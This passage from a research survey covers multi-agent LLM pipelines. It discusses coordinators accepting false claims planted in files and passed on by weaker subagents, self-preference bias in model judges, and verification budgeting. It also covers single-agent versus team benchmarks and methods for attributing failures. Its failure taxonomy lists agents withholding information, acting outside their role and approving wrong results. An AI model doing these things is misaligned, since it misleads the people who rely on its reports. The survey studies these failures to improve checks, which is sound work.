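Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested the same coordinator with and without access to the source files. They put false information among genuine files and asked 180 questions about them. When the coordinator, Claude Opus 5, read the files itself, it accepted the false claim once. When it delegated the reading to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it accepted the claim 75 times. When it delegated to a second copy of Opus 5, it never accepted the claim.

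The weaker model reported the sign that something was wrong in only 96 of the 180 cases, and the coordinator still accepted the false claim in 21 of those. Haiku 4.5 had accepted the claim 136 times when it answered alone, so the coordinator reduced the number of errors but still did far worse than it did on its own. It also made about half as many tool calls when it delegated, which suggests that delegation removed the occasion to check. Wang and Mannby offer this as a hypothesis because they did not test the effect of forcing or forbidding a check. In simulations, five other coordinating models repeated a misled subagent's error in 751 of 757 trials.

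These figures come from cases where the coordinator would have recognised the falsehood if it had read the document itself. It accepted some other false documents nearly every time even when it read them directly, so delegating the reading could hardly make the results worse. The insurer should therefore not try to save money by giving the documents to the weakest model.

A coordinator that checks findings can also make correct ones wrong, so a developer has to count both the errors it fixes and the errors it introduces. *CARE* (2026), a system that answers questions about medical images, records how often its coordinator corrects an expert model's wrong answer and how often it overwrites a right one.

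### Bias in model judges

Developers often use a language model as the judge in a gate, especially where there is no coded test. Goel and colleagues found that such judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Many also favour their own answers.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates this from bias by comparing the score a judge gives its own answer with a "gold" judgment that stands in for the answer's real quality. It counts as bias only the amount by which the judge's score exceeds the gold judgment.

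*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every judge it tested on tasks with images and text. Judges from the Qwen family also favored another Qwen model in nine of 12 comparisons between different models. *UDA* (2025), however, found that some models underrate themselves. It compared each judge's marks for its own answers with other judges' marks, and the differences ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions.

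According to research that *UDA* cites, large models tend to favour their own answers even when these are anonymous, and showing which model wrote each answer reduces this preference in large models but increases it in smaller ones. Some judges also prefer whichever answer comes first or last.

An insurer that uses the same model for its coverage agent and its gate therefore can't assume that the model will be a strict or a lenient judge at the gate. The insurer has to test the judge on claims whose right answer it already knows. It should also check what the judge counts as an error, because a judge like the one Rodrigues first used would mark down an agent for reporting another agent's mistake.

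### Choosing what to check

Every check takes money or tokens. Anchan and Sen point out that the check and any second attempt come out of the same budget as the work, so a high detection rate alone does not make a check worthwhile.

Researchers disagree about which steps to check first. *Sherlock* (2025) prioritizes the final step because it determines the result, followed by the initial steps and then the steps with the most inputs. Singh and Pawar would start with the first handoff and leave out the last gate. Both put early steps ahead of most intermediate ones, and *From Local Errors to System Failures* gives a reason to do so. An error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 to 4 for an error given to a single agent. The document reader's record is one such shared input.

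The final step needs its own check because the coordinator can introduce errors after the specialists' reports have passed their checks. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined three research systems and found that 84.7%, 52.6% and 100% of the errors in their final reports originated with the coordinator. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found late checks efficient for programming agents. The agents solved 76.6% of problems when 4% of steps were checked, all at the end of the job, and 75.0% when every fifth step was checked. That difference is small, but the late checks covered about a fifth as many steps.

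When a panel of agents votes, checking the closest votes can leave fewer or more errors than checking votes at random, depending on how strongly a shared fault, such as a bad source, misleads the agents. Krishnamaneni (2026) shows this by calculation in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. Nine agents each err 20% of the time, except in the 10% of cases where the shared fault misleads them. A checker errs 2% of the time. If the fault raises the agents' error rate to 80%, checking the closest quarter or so of the votes leaves 7.9% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% for the same number of random checks. If it raises the rate to 90%, checking close votes leaves 10.0% wrong and random checks leave 9.4%. The best policy in that case starts with the unanimous votes, 24% of which are wrong, and leaves 6.7% of verdicts wrong.

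The checker must not be misled by the same source as the agent it checks. In the 80% case, if the bad source always misleads the checker too, checking every verdict leaves 11.8% wrong, slightly more than the 11.6% without checks. These figures come from a mathematical model without live agents, but the model fits the insurer's situation, in which everyone relies on one record.

False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. *The More the Better?* (2026) calculates what share of a reviewer's warnings would be true in a financial review. For a small model, the share falls from 69% when 37% of the items are defective to 7% when 2% are. For the strongest single agent, it stays at 100%, but for a team of agents using the same model, it falls to 60%. These projections assume that the reviewers' measured error rates stay the same as defects become rarer. Besides taking time to read, a false alarm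 can lead agents to damage correct work, as *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) documents.

Expected loss, the probability of an error multiplied by its cost, puts these considerations on one scale. Let μ be the chance that a judgment is wrong, r the check's repair rate, h its harm rate, L the cost of a wrong decision and k the cost of the check. The expected gain from one check is

L × (μr − (1 − μ)h) − k

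In an invented example, the insurer's record is wrong for 4% of all claims. The coverage agent is about to apply an exclusion in 10% of claims, and the record is wrong for 20% of those. A check against the original documents repairs 75% of wrong records and spoils 1% of right ones. Every wrong record leads to a wrong decision, which costs $1,000. The table gives the average gain per claim received for two checks with the same repair and harm rates, a cheap one by a model and an expensive one.

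| | Check every claim | Check only before an exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Check costs 2 dollars | +18.40 | +14.00 |
| Check costs 40 dollars | −19.60 | +10.20 |

The cheap check is worth running on every claim, although three quarters of its benefit comes from a tenth of the claims. The expensive check is worth its cost only if the insurer limits it to that tenth.

A similar calculation shows how much a better check is worth. By the rule in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a stronger check pays if its extra cost is no more than

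λ(1 − g)μ(ρ₂ − ρ₁)

where λ is the cost of a wrong result, g is the chance that the next agent makes an error of its own, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of wrong inputs that the weaker and the stronger check repair. If the coverage agent errs by itself 5% of the time, raising the repair rate from 75% to 95% is worth up to 38 dollars per claim before an exclusion, but only 7.60 dollars on the average claim. The factor (1 − g) is there because a check on the record can't prevent the coverage agent's own mistakes. The rule leaves out harm, so it overstates the value of a check that often raises false alarms.

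All these results depend on whose loss the insurer counts. A wrongful refusal costs the customer the full 1,000 dollars, but if few customers complain, it might cost the insurer only 50 on average. With that figure, the expensive check before an exclusion loses about 33 dollars per checked claim instead of gaining 102, so an insurer that considered only its own costs would drop it.

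## Whether several agents do better than one

Every check at a handoff costs money, so an insurer may ask whether it needs the handoffs at all. A single agent could read the plumber's note, look up the exclusion, go through the customer's earlier claims and decide, all in one context window. It could still misread the note, but the note would be in its context when it applied the exclusion.

### The case for each side

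Several agents can search at the same time and finish a large job much sooner. Each has its own context window, so together they can read more than one model can hold, and none has its context filled with the others' failed attempts. The developer can give each agent different tools, instructions and access rights. For example, only a fraud agent might be allowed to open a customer's earlier claims. A second agent can also review work without knowing the reasoning behind it, which an agent rereading its own work cannot do. Teams can have these advantages even if they reason no better than one agent.

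A single agent can do in sequence whatever a team does in parallel, as long as the material fits in its context. It keeps the evidence next to the conclusions, and its later choices can take account of its earlier ones, which is the core of Cognition's argument for a single agent. It also uses its whole budget on the task, while a team uses part of its budget on exchanging messages, which Kim and colleagues call a "coordination tax". The data processing inequality also favours a single agent, as long as it makes full use of its context.

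Both cases can be right, for different jobs. Experiments have to show which jobs favour which side, and by how much.

### 260 configurations

The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, in which Kim and colleagues tested one agent against four multi-agent arrangements. The 2026 revision uses six benchmarks (sets of tasks with known solutions). It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks and eight models on the other two. Each model was tested in all five arrangements, for a total of 260 configurations. The prompts and tools were the same throughout.

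The table gives one agent's average success rate, then the relative change with three of the multi-agent arrangements.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Central coordinator | Peer exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Programming | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
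| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The average change across all benchmarks and multi-agent arrangements, including the hybrid, is −0.3%. It depends heavily on which tasks are in the sample. Without the financial tasks it would be about −15%, and without the planning tasks about +10%.

Kim and colleagues examined the traces to explain the two extremes. In the planning tasks, an agent makes objects in the game Minecraft from the materials it has. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. With a central coordinator, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked the materials and a third made the wall. The recipe took only one lookup and every agent could already see the materials, so the first two agents contributed little beyond extra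 messages.

In a financial task about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's official filings, and spent its next five turns following leads one at a time, but its research was still too narrow. The coordinated team divided the question into regulatory news, filings and effects on the company's operations. Three agents researched these at the same time, and the coordinator combined their findings.

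The explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results and didn't separately measure how well each task divides. They give each benchmark a complexity score, but the scores for finance (0.407) and planning (0.419) are nearly the same. The score also partly reflects how much coordination hurt performance, so it can't explain that effect.

By this reasoning, the insurer's claim is more like the wall than the merger. Whether the policy covers the loss depends on the contents of only a few documents. Another agent could usefully work in parallel only on the search through the customer's earlier claims.

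It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. The study reports matched budgets, with a mean of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But according to its appendix, a single agent could run for at most ten iterations, while three specialists under a coordinator could run for up to 45 between them. The single agent and the coordinated team also had almost equal success rates, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which would mean that the team used about three times as many tokens. If so, some of the team's gain in finance may have come from the extra work, and its losses elsewhere are stronger evidence against coordination.

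### The 17-fold amplification of errors

A much-quoted result of the study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents only 4.4 times. This cannot mean that independent agents produced 17 times as many wrong results. A single agent failed in 53.4% of attempts, so even a team that failed every time would have failed only 1.87 times as often.

The two figures are estimates of the extra work that results from failures of coordination, which Kim and colleagues derived from the tokens in the traces. For the results themselves they define a separate measure, the task-level amplification:

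A = (1 − P(team)) / (1 − P(single))

Here P is the share of tasks solved. The paper reports A as about 1.1 to 1.3, but its own success rates give lower values. A is 1.18 (0.630/0.534) for independent agents, 1.01 (0.537/0.534) for central coordination and 0.98 for peer exchange, which fails slightly less often than a single agent. These success rates match the averages of the first four benchmarks, although the paper presents them as covering six. With all six, A is about 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for central coordination.

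Kim and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical estimate of how much each property of a system contributes to its success. The trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658, where a value below 0.05 usually counts as significant). But each arrangement has a single amplification value for all benchmarks, so the regression had only five values and could hardly separate amplification from the other differences between the arrangements. The result therefore doesn't show that the spread of errors is harmless.

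The study's count of error types is better evidence that a coordinator catches mistakes. Agents overlooked something they had already established at a rate of 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline and 8.3% with a central coordinator. Contradictions fell from between 12.3% and 18.7% to 9.1%. But the coordinated teams did not solve more tasks on average than single agents, so either these errors rarely determined whether a task was solved or coordination caused other failures that offset the benefit.

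### When one agent is already good

The finding that held up best is that extra agents help less once a single agent succeeds in about 45% of cases. In the programming tasks, for example, the small model GPT-5 nano solved one of 20 problems alone and seven with a central coordinator. The much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 15 alone and 14 with a coordinator.

The same pattern appears in the programming and command-line results, which list nine models for each benchmark. The best multi-agent arrangement beat the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent succeeded less than 45% of the time, but in only one of the other nine.

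Choosing the best of four arrangements after seeing the results makes the teams look better, but the pattern remains with central coordination alone. Central coordination gained an average of 5.6 percentage points in the first group. In the second, it lost in all nine cases, by an average of 13.9 points.

Chance alone could produce part of this pattern. Each score comes from only 20 tasks and is typically uncertain by 20 points in either direction. The single agent's score decides which group a case belongs to and is also the baseline for the team's gain. When the single agent does well by chance, the case therefore ends up in the upper group and the team looks worse. A second run of the single agent, used only as the baseline, would remove this effect.

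The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The regression term for shrinking gains has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 results count as independent, but 0.105 after Kim and colleagues account for the results coming from only six benchmarks. The term that remains significant after both of the paper's corrections shows only that systems of all kinds tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well.

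The 45% figure is a rough guide at best. On office work, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and peer exchange still improved on that. On command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, and central coordination made the results considerably worse. Coordination may not help even when a single agent's low success rate leaves room for improvement.

Kim and colleagues turned their regression into a formula for choosing an arrangement, which picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. It did less well on newer models. In web research tests with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the formula picked the hybrid for all three models, but another arrangement did best in each case.

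The agents in the study shared the same tools and mostly the same model, so it provides little evidence about specialists with their own tools or access. It is also a poor test of separate contexts, because the token budgets were small and separate contexts help most when the material is too long for one agent. All the models in the main comparison are now at least a generation old.

### One agent with the whole budget

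Comparisons between a single agent and a team often give the single agent a basic prompt and a small budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, by Tran and Kiela, instead gave one agent the entire thinking budget that a team had to share. It tested four models, both as a single agent and in five multi-agent designs, on questions that required linking several facts. The table shows the average share of correct answers for one agent, a sequential team and two agents that debate.

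| Maximum thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, one agent had the highest average, although debate came close when the budget was large. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate reached 47.0% at 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9% for one agent and 45.5% for one agent told to analyse the question first. The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent generally used fewer tokens than the teams.

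Tran and Kiela also compared the reasoning of a single agent and a sequential team, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things per question. This breadth helped on 72 of 1,175 questions, which only the team answered correctly. On 124 others, only the single agent was right, often because the team had strayed from the question. Always choosing the correct answer when either was right would have raised accuracy from the single agent's 33% to 39%, but the team's way of combining its work did not achieve that gain.

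When the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones or with a blank symbol, the sequential team beat the single agent, but at 30% the single agent was still ahead. The single agent kept a small lead even when they deleted 70% of the tokens, and it also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. This test, which they ran with only one model, suggests that dividing the work helps when the material is misleading or garbled, and that a longer text is not enough by itself to give the team an advantage. The experiments used no tools, so they don't apply to tasks in which several agents search different databases.

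### Five doctors in one model

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, is a prominent example of a gain from coordination. Nori, Daswani and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The system starts with a short description of the patient and must ask questions and order tests before committing to a diagnosis. Another model has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. A third model grades the diagnosis, and the researchers add up the cost of the tests and visits.

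| | Correct diagnoses | Average medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 with a basic prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single model plays five doctors in MAI-DxO. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. Another looks for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders a test or gives a diagnosis.

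The cheaper version's accuracy differed from o3's by only four cases, at less than a third of the cost. But o3's basic prompt told it to ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis and did not mention money, while one of the five doctors was there specifically to limit spending. A single agent told to save money and given the same list of duties might have achieved much of the saving. Without that comparison, the result supports giving a model a good procedure but doesn't show whether the procedure needs several agents. If an agent is defined as one model in one loop, MAI-DxO may even be a single agent that plays several parts.

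The most accurate version solved 21 more cases than o3 alone, a larger gain. Nori and colleagues also used model ensembling, which combines several of a model's answers, so the debate between roles may not be the only cause.

### Coordinators that learn to delegate

In the experiments so far, the coordinator was a general model that followed written instructions, so a poor result might show only that the model was bad at delegating. The Chinese company Moonshot trained a model specifically to coordinate other agents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a coordinator that creates its own specialists and decides when to run them in parallel. Moonshot announced this "agent swarm" as a research preview. In the literature that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys, Kimi is the only public industrial system whose developers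 explicitly disclose training the coordinator this way.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens the behaviour that earns a higher reward. Moonshot kept the specialists fixed and trained only the coordinator, because a right or wrong final answer doesn't reveal which specialist did good work. The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(result)

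The first part of the reward is for creating specialists, because the coordinator otherwise tends to do everything itself. That part alone would teach it to create specialists for no purpose, so the second part rewards subtasks that specialists complete. The last part rewards solving the task. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the first two parts, to zero over the course of training, so that in the end only the result counted.

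Moonshot measures the swarm's work in critical steps, which include the coordinator's steps and those of the slowest specialist in each parallel group. Suppose the coordinator takes one step to start three specialists, which take six, eight and ten steps. The total is 25 steps, but only 11 are critical. If each specialist took eight steps instead, the total would be the same, but only nine would be critical. Training with this measure teaches the coordinator to save time by dividing the work well, and it gives no credit for adding a specialist that doesn't shorten the job.

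In searches for many items at once, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. It scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent, on a measure that combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that are reported. Advocates of dividing the work expect this advantage from parallel search. The result does not show that a team makes better use of a fixed amount of work, because under a limit on critical steps a swarm can do several times as much work as a single agent. An insurer that pays by the token would pay for all 25 steps in the example. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the training, because the swarm was compared with a single agent and not with an untrained coordinator.

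*SwarmBench* (2026) compares how well models coordinate such swarms. Kimi K2.5 ran the most specialists at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes the time saved to avoiding idle waiting and repeated work, regardless of the number of agents.

Even a well-trained coordinator depends on its specialists. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company, a weak coordinator with strong specialists did better than a strong coordinator with weak specialists for all three companies. For example, the scores were 42% and 37% for Anthropic's models and 21% and 19% for OpenAI's. The differences are small, but they agree with Wang and Mannby's finding that a strong coordinator often accepted a weaker model's misreadings.

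### Whether stronger models need less division

Some results suggest that dividing work among agents becomes less useful as models improve. Tran and Kiela ran successive Gemini models on the harder questions without a limit on thinking. Both the single agent and the sequential team improved with newer, stronger models, but the team never gained a consistent advantage. When Kim and colleagues varied the size of the team, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents in peer exchange.

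However, the three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on web research all did better in their best multi-agent arrangement than alone. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% of tasks solved to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three have the same score on a general index of model ability, higher than any model in the main comparison. The size of the gain therefore seems to depend more on how well one agent does on the particular task than on how strong the model is in general. This reading is tentative because it rests on only three models and on the best of four arrangements, picked afterwards.

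If this is right, a stronger model makes dividing the work among agents less useful for tasks the model already does well, but people may then give it harder tasks for which division helps again. Programming may be an example. Anthropic advised against using several agents for most programming a year before Sumner used them, with a stronger model, to rewrite Bun. Some reasons to divide work also don't depend on how strong the model is. A stronger model still has to work through its steps in order, and a company may still want to keep some files from some agents.

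To settle the question, researchers would have to separate the effect of stronger models from that of easier tasks. They could give each generation of models tasks on which its single agent succeeds equally often, say 35% of the time, so that newer models get harder tasks. They would choose the multi-agent arrangement in advance, count every token used by it and by the single agent, and measure the single agent's baseline in a separate run. If the gain from extra agents still shrank from one generation to the next, stronger models would need less division of work. If it stayed the same, the gains on today's tasks would be disappearing only because those tasks had become easy.

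The insurer's question is simpler because household claims do not get harder each year. Whenever a new model appears, the insurer can run a single agent and its current pipeline on the same closed claims, then compare their wrong decisions and costs. As models improve, a single agent will probably become as accurate as the pipeline. The insurer would then need its specialist agents only for other reasons, such as restricting access to customers' files or getting a second opinion from an agent that has not seen the first.

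## Finding which agent caused a failure

When the insurer runs its pipeline on closed claims, it gets a list of wrong decisions. To fix them, its developers need to know where each failure began, so they can tell which agent to change, and what kind of failure it was, so they can tell what to change about that agent. In the invented claim for the kitchen floor, the failure was a misread document, and it began at the document reader's first step.

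### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which much of the later research uses. Expert annotators read 150 traces closely, named the recurring faults and refined the definitions. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.88). A language model then helped apply the definitions to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent systems.

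| Group | Mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent repeats finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses earlier context | 2.8% |
| | Unawareness of stopping conditions | An agent doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
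| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | An agent starts over without reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead despite unclear instructions | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something it knows | 0.8% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what it was told | 1.9% |
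| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | An agent stops before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check approves a wrong result | 9.1% |

As with the handoff faults earlier, these are shares of the failures, not failure rates. Other charts in the same paper give somewhat different shares, so the rough sizes are more reliable than the decimals.

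The shares also depend on which systems the traces came from. Withheld information makes up less than 1% of failures here, while Lin and colleagues attribute 29.1% of the errors in messages between agents to missing details. Part of the reason may be that the agents in the MAST traces shared a workspace. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset require such a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. Those three modes account for 20.7% of the failures in the table.

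None of the fourteen modes covers a plain misreading. For the kitchen floor, an annotator would probably choose "no or incomplete verification", because nobody compared the record with the plumber's note. That label is correct and suggests a useful repair, but it doesn't identify the document reader as the source of the misreading.

A failure mode can also be present in a run without causing it to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) looked for MAST's modes in successful runs as well as failed ones. Incorrect verification appeared in 66%, 83% and 94% of the failed runs of three models, but also in 14%, 43% and 50% of their successful runs. A developer who reads only failed traces will find incorrect verification in most of them and may blame it too often.

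### What the arrangement of agents reveals

The way agents are linked can suggest what kind of failure occurred. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, sorted 851 of the MAST traces by how the agents were linked. In pipelines where work only moves forward, agents withheld or ignored information more often than the overall pattern would predict. In those with a central coordinator, verification failures were more common. An insurer whose pipeline has a coordinator should therefore examine its verification steps early in an investigation.

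The association is statistically strong, but in these traces it could be due to the software framework the agents ran on rather than their arrangement. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore built all four of their arrangements in a single framework, and they report similar patterns. Their more detailed findings are less reliable because the paper describes some MAST codes differently from the original taxonomy. For example, it treats the code for a conversation reset as a role violation.

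They then gave a language model the trace, the arrangement, a description of the arrangement's typical failures and how often each one occurred in other traces with that arrangement. They scored its labels by macro-F1, which combines missed failures and false alarms into a score for each type of failure, then averages those scores. A perfect score is 1. The extra information raised a small model's score from 0.173 to 0.350, or to 0.346 when the software inferred the arrangement from the trace. The larger gpt-5.4 scored 0.372 from the trace alone and 0.399 with the extra information. Some of the small model's gain may come from knowing which failures are common, and even the best score is far below 1.

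### The decisive error

To locate a failure, researchers usually ask which correction would have prevented it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a definition. Let τ be the trace of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. A mistake is a pair (i, t), meaning that agent i did something wrong at step t. Now replace that action with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and let the later steps follow from the change. Call the new trace τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

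Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If a trace contains several decisive errors, the one with the smallest t counts as the root cause.

In the kitchen-floor claim, correcting the document reader's record leads the coverage agent to find the loss covered, and the insurer pays. The insurer also pays if only the coverage agent's finding is corrected, or if only the coordinator's "refuse" is changed to "pay". In any pipeline, replacing a wrong final output with the right one repairs the result. The counterfactual test therefore leaves three candidates, and the rule of choosing the earliest singles out the document reader.

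A stricter reading counts a step as a mistake only if the agent erred given what it had received. The coverage agent applied the exclusion correctly to its record, and the coordinator followed its rule, so the document reader is the only remaining candidate. Zhang, Yin and colleagues let the annotators decide what counts as a mistake.

Blaming the earliest mistake is also a convention, and some researchers reject it. Barrak's rule, described earlier, likewise blames the first stage whose mistake nobody repaired. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which the failure became inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch the mistake, the run is still recoverable until that agent misses it.

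Suppose the insurer adds a gate that compares the record with the plumber's note, and the gate lets "long-term seepage" through. The document reader is still at fault under the first definition, but the gate is at fault under the second. Given the same trace, a team would therefore work on either reading or checking, depending on which definition it used.

### Two wrong refusals

In another invented claim, the coverage agent wrongly finds that the policy does not cover the loss, and the fraud agent wrongly finds that the claim is not genuine. The coordinator pays only if both agents find for the claimant. Correcting only one mistake leaves the other in place, so the insurer still refuses. Neither mistake is decisive, although together they caused the refusal.

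Overruling the coordinator's refusal is the only correction that would fix the failure by itself. If the refusal counts as a mistake, the definition assigns the failure to the coordinator, the only agent that did its job. Otherwise, the definition identifies no cause.

One reading of the definition avoids this problem. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which could mean that every later mistake disappears along with the first. But then the first mistake in the trace would always be the root cause, so the test would add nothing.

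Two older ideas handle the case better. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make this one matter. Their measure suits votes. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the outcome, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each voter in the majority has a degree of 1. In the insurance claim, someone has to correct one specialist before correcting the other makes a difference. So k is 1, and each specialist's degree is one half.

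The second idea is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Here it divides a repair among the mistakes. Let v(S) be 1 if correcting the mistakes in the set S leads to payment, and 0 if it doesn't. With n mistakes in total, the share of mistake i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

summed over every set S that doesn't contain i. In words, correct the mistakes one at a time in every possible order, note which correction turns the refusal into a payment, and average over the orders. With two specialists there are two orders, and the second correction makes the difference in both. Each specialist therefore gets one half again.

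The two measures part company if the coordinator's refusal counts as a third mistake.

| | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Only the specialists' findings count | Coverage 1/2, fraud 1/2 | Coverage 1/2, fraud 1/2 |
| The coordinator's refusal counts too | Coverage 1/2, fraud 1/2, coordinator 1 | Coverage 1/6, fraud 1/6, coordinator 2/3 |

Three mistakes can be corrected in six different orders, and in four of them the coordinator's correction is the one that repairs the result. Shapley values always add up to the whole repair, so a larger share for the coordinator leaves less for the specialists. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. Neither formula can determine whether following a rule was a mistake, and that judgment changes the numbers more than the choice of formula does.

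Without averaging, blame can depend on the order in which agents report. When no single correction is enough, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In this claim, correcting either specialist alone doesn't reduce the failure, so the two tie. The paper's program, however, corrects the steps in order from the beginning of the trace and scores each one by what its correction adds to the previous ones. That score would put all the blame on whichever specialist reported second.

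The Shapley value avoids this problem but needs many runs. Ten mistakes can be corrected in 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs several runs because agents don't behave identically every time. For an insurer, it is practical only after a method that needs fewer runs has narrowed the trace to a few possible causes.

### The first benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the decisive error by reading a log. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that need web searches and several steps of reasoning. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or nearly half an hour each. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

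GPT-4o then read the logs in one of three ways. The table averages its accuracy over two types of systems, and over tests where GPT-4o did and did not have the right answer to the original question.

| How the model read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Choosing one half, then half of that, and so on | 40.5% | 13.6% |
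| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's summary gives 53.5% and 14.2% as the results of "the best method", but they belong to different methods. The 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent came from having a model read the whole log, which helps it compare the agents. The 14.2% accuracy in identifying the step came from having it read one step at a time, which helps it locate the error. With both methods, accuracy for the step fell to almost zero on the longest logs, of around 100 steps. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not do consistently better.

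In a system with several fixed agents, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures over many runs, even though they were often wrong about single runs. An insurer could use such results to decide which agent to improve first, but they would be a poor basis for telling an individual customer why it had refused a claim.

### Full traces and causal graphs

Some of those low scores reflect missing information. The logs in Who&When record what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues examined all 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

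They collected 220 new failures with complete traces from three systems, one of which is a single agent with separate modules for planning and using tools. Their best method for reading a stored trace used an agent that could search the trace and was given the right answer to the task. The table shows what happened when they removed parts of the trace. The metadata includes the task, the agents' configuration and the design of the system.

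| Trace | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper describes the difference between the first and last rows as a 76% improvement in finding the step, which is about 13 percentage points in absolute terms. Even with the complete trace, the agent picks the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time. Letting it re-run the system from a suspected step raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more failures correctly located out of 220.

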